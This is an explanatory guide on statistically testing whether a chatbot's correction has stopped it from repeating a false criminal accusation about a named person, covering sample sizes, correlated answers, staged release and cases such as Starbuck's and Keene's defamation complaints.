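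Some test questions should be as loaded as real searches. According to PPC Land, the people who found the false summaries in the Munich case had searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "fraud scheme". An employer who vaguely remembers the scandal might type "Nora Veldt bribery conviction".

The tester should run the questions on the uncorrected model first, because a question that never produced the accusation there provides little evidence that the correction worked. Some questions should also be new to whoever built the remedy, since a model can learn to answer the questions used in its training and few others.

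All of these tests need to run with the block off, because the block could make a failed correction look successful. A second run with the normal settings shows what users will see. The tester should group the answers by whether they give the true account, repeat the target falsehood, make another false claim, or refuse or abstain. These groups cover the four editing criteria. A developer can also add internal tests for suppression.

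### How many answers are enough

Suppose the corrected model still accuses Veldt in a share *p* of its answers. The chance that *n* independent answers contain no accusation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. With no failures, the bounds are:

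| Independent answers | Upper bound | False statements in 10,000 queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | About 580 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 300 clean answers can't rule out 100 false accusations in 10,000 queries. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula for error bars would hide this. It calculates the standard error as

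√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

where *q* is the share of failures in the test. With no failures, the result is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. They recommend other methods, including a Bayesian one that gives almost the same one-sided bound as the formula above. Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval will show a slightly higher limit, about 1.2% for 300 answers with the exact method.

The operator should base the number of answers it tests on the number of questions it expects. If users will ask about Veldt *Q* times before the next test, and the operator wants to rule out an average of more than *k* false accusations in that time, it needs about 3*Q*/*k* test answers with no false accusations. With 200 questions and a limit of one accusation, it needs 600 answers. For a politician who attracts 10,000 questions, it would need 30,000 with the same limit.

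The bound applies only to the kind of question in the test. If a tester divides 300 answers equally among six groups, each group has 50, and its bound is 5.8%. Hiring advice could do Veldt the most damage, so that group should have at least 300 answers of its own.

Software can grade most of the answers, but its mistakes affect the bound. If it misses half of the accusations, finding none in 300 answers rules out only accusation rates above about 2%. People should read everything the software flags and a sample of the answers it passes.

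### Why repeated answers count for less

Suppose 5% of the wordings that users choose always produce the accusation and the rest never do. A tester who picks one wording at random and asks it 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. If the tester instead picks 300 wordings at random and asks each once, that chance falls to about one in five million.

Answers to the same question are not independent draws, as Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A formula from survey sampling, given in *GYROval* (2026), estimates how much information is lost. It divides the number of answers by

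1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of answers per wording and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same wording. Suppose a tester asks ten wordings 30 times each:

| Correlation (ρ) | 300 answers are worth about | Approximate upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

A tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because all the results are the same. *evalci* (2026) describes software that estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related answers, but resampling can't produce a failure if the original set has none. The tester can estimate ρ from the uncorrected model's answers, though the correction may have changed ρ. A simpler method is to use 300 different wordings and count one answer to each.

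Answers to different wordings of the same question can also be correlated. Miller examined a math test that asks the same 250 questions in ten languages and found that treating all 2,500 versions as independent made the standard error 1.9 times too small. The 2,500 versions were therefore about as informative as 700 independent questions. Hundreds of paraphrases from one language model may have the same problem, so it helps to collect questions written by several people and anonymized questions from real users.

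Repeating a question still shows how often that question fails. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, argue that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few questions most likely to produce the unwanted behavior. A tester should therefore find the wordings that most often made the uncorrected model accuse Veldt, ask each one hundreds of times, and keep those results separate from the main count.

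The tester should also use the same randomness setting as the deployed chatbot. Miller advises against lowering it to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behavior.

### Releasing the correction and lifting the block

The operator should leave the block in place when it first releases the correction. If the correction works, the block should have almost nothing to stop. Whenever it does stop an answer, someone can read that answer and decide whether it was a real accusation or a false alarm. This tests the correction on real questions without exposing Veldt to its failures, though it will miss accusations that the block doesn't recognize.

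The operator can lift the block when all of these are true:

- The exact version that users will get has met the chosen bound with the block off.
- It gives the true account, or the operator has openly chosen to have it decline.
- Answers about namesakes and unrelated subjects have not become less accurate.
- The block has stopped no real accusation during a trial period set in advance, such as a month.

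If users ask about Veldt only a few times a month, a trial period without problems is weak evidence that the correction worked, so the operator has to decide mainly on the test results. If the correction fails, the operator should renew the block with a new expiry date and tell her why. It should lift the block early if the complaint turns out to be false, as a complaint from Nora Feldt would be.

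The record of the case should then contain:

- the original complaint, the evidence and the likely origin of the falsehood
- the exact filter entry, correction or training documents, and who approved them
- the versions of the model, system prompt and search tool
- every test question, answer and grade, with the totals for each group
- the dates of the block, the release, the end of the block and the next test

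This file links Veldt's name to a false accusation, so the operator should limit access to it and keep it out of future training data. Veldt should get a short summary that states whether the operator suppressed the claim or tried to repair the model.

### When the complaint comes back

A company may close a complaint before its chatbot stops making false claims, as Starbuck alleges Meta did. He discovered in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot was falsely linking him to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Meta told his lawyer on August 23 that it had taken sufficient steps and considered the matter closed, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck sues Meta, claiming AI chatbot defamed him*.

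Robby Starbuck's lawsuit says that Meta later removed his name from its chatbot's written answers (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). Starbuck objected that the chatbot still showed news stories containing his name, and that users could then ask about him. After he sued in April 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologized that "the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem".

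James Keene, an author and self-described former FBI operative, has made similar allegations against Google. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he complained in May 2025 that AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence, and again after another statement in June. He says Google apologized privately and blamed an unknown AI error. His amended complaint alleges that the life sentence claim reappeared in June 2026 and that later summaries called him a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin". As of mid-October, Google had not responded to the amended complaint, and no court has decided whether its allegations are true.

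In the Munich case, Google asked for more information on February 24, 2026, according to PPC Land. That was 22 days after the first complaint and two weeks after the publisher found a similar summary.

These cases can't show how often corrections fail, because people whose complaints succeed have little reason to sue. Developers don't seem to publish figures on how often a corrected falsehood returns.

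A repeat complaint should reopen the old case. If the claim is the same, the operator can rerun the saved questions on the old and new versions of the model to find out whether the correction never worked or a later change undid it. If the claim is new, as many of those about Starbuck and Keene were, the operator needs a broader remedy, such as requiring a source for every claim about the person's criminal record.

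### Retesting across releases

An operator should retest after changing the model, its compression, the system prompt, the search tool or the filter. A correction to one model doesn't automatically carry over to its successor. Starbuck's first complaint was about Bard, which Google combined with its newer Gemini only two months later. A business using an API should stay on a fixed version if the developer offers one, and test the next version before switching. If no fixed version is available, the business should retest on a schedule, because the model may change without notice.

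Miller recommends giving both versions the same questions and comparing the results question by question. This reduces random variation because the same questions tend to be hard for both. In one of his examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the paired comparison reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

Clean results from an earlier release don't count toward the bound for a new one. A fresh set of 300 independent questions has a 95% chance of detecting an accusation that has returned in 1% of answers, but the chance falls to 26% if it has returned in only 0.1%.

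An operator that asked 300 questions about each of 5,000 corrections would have to check 1.5 million answers. It could instead ask 20 about each and save the full test for serious accusations and any correction that fails one of the 20. Twenty independent questions have a 96% chance of catching a falsehood that has returned in 15% of answers. The 100,000 answers would also show whether the new release had weakened corrections in general.
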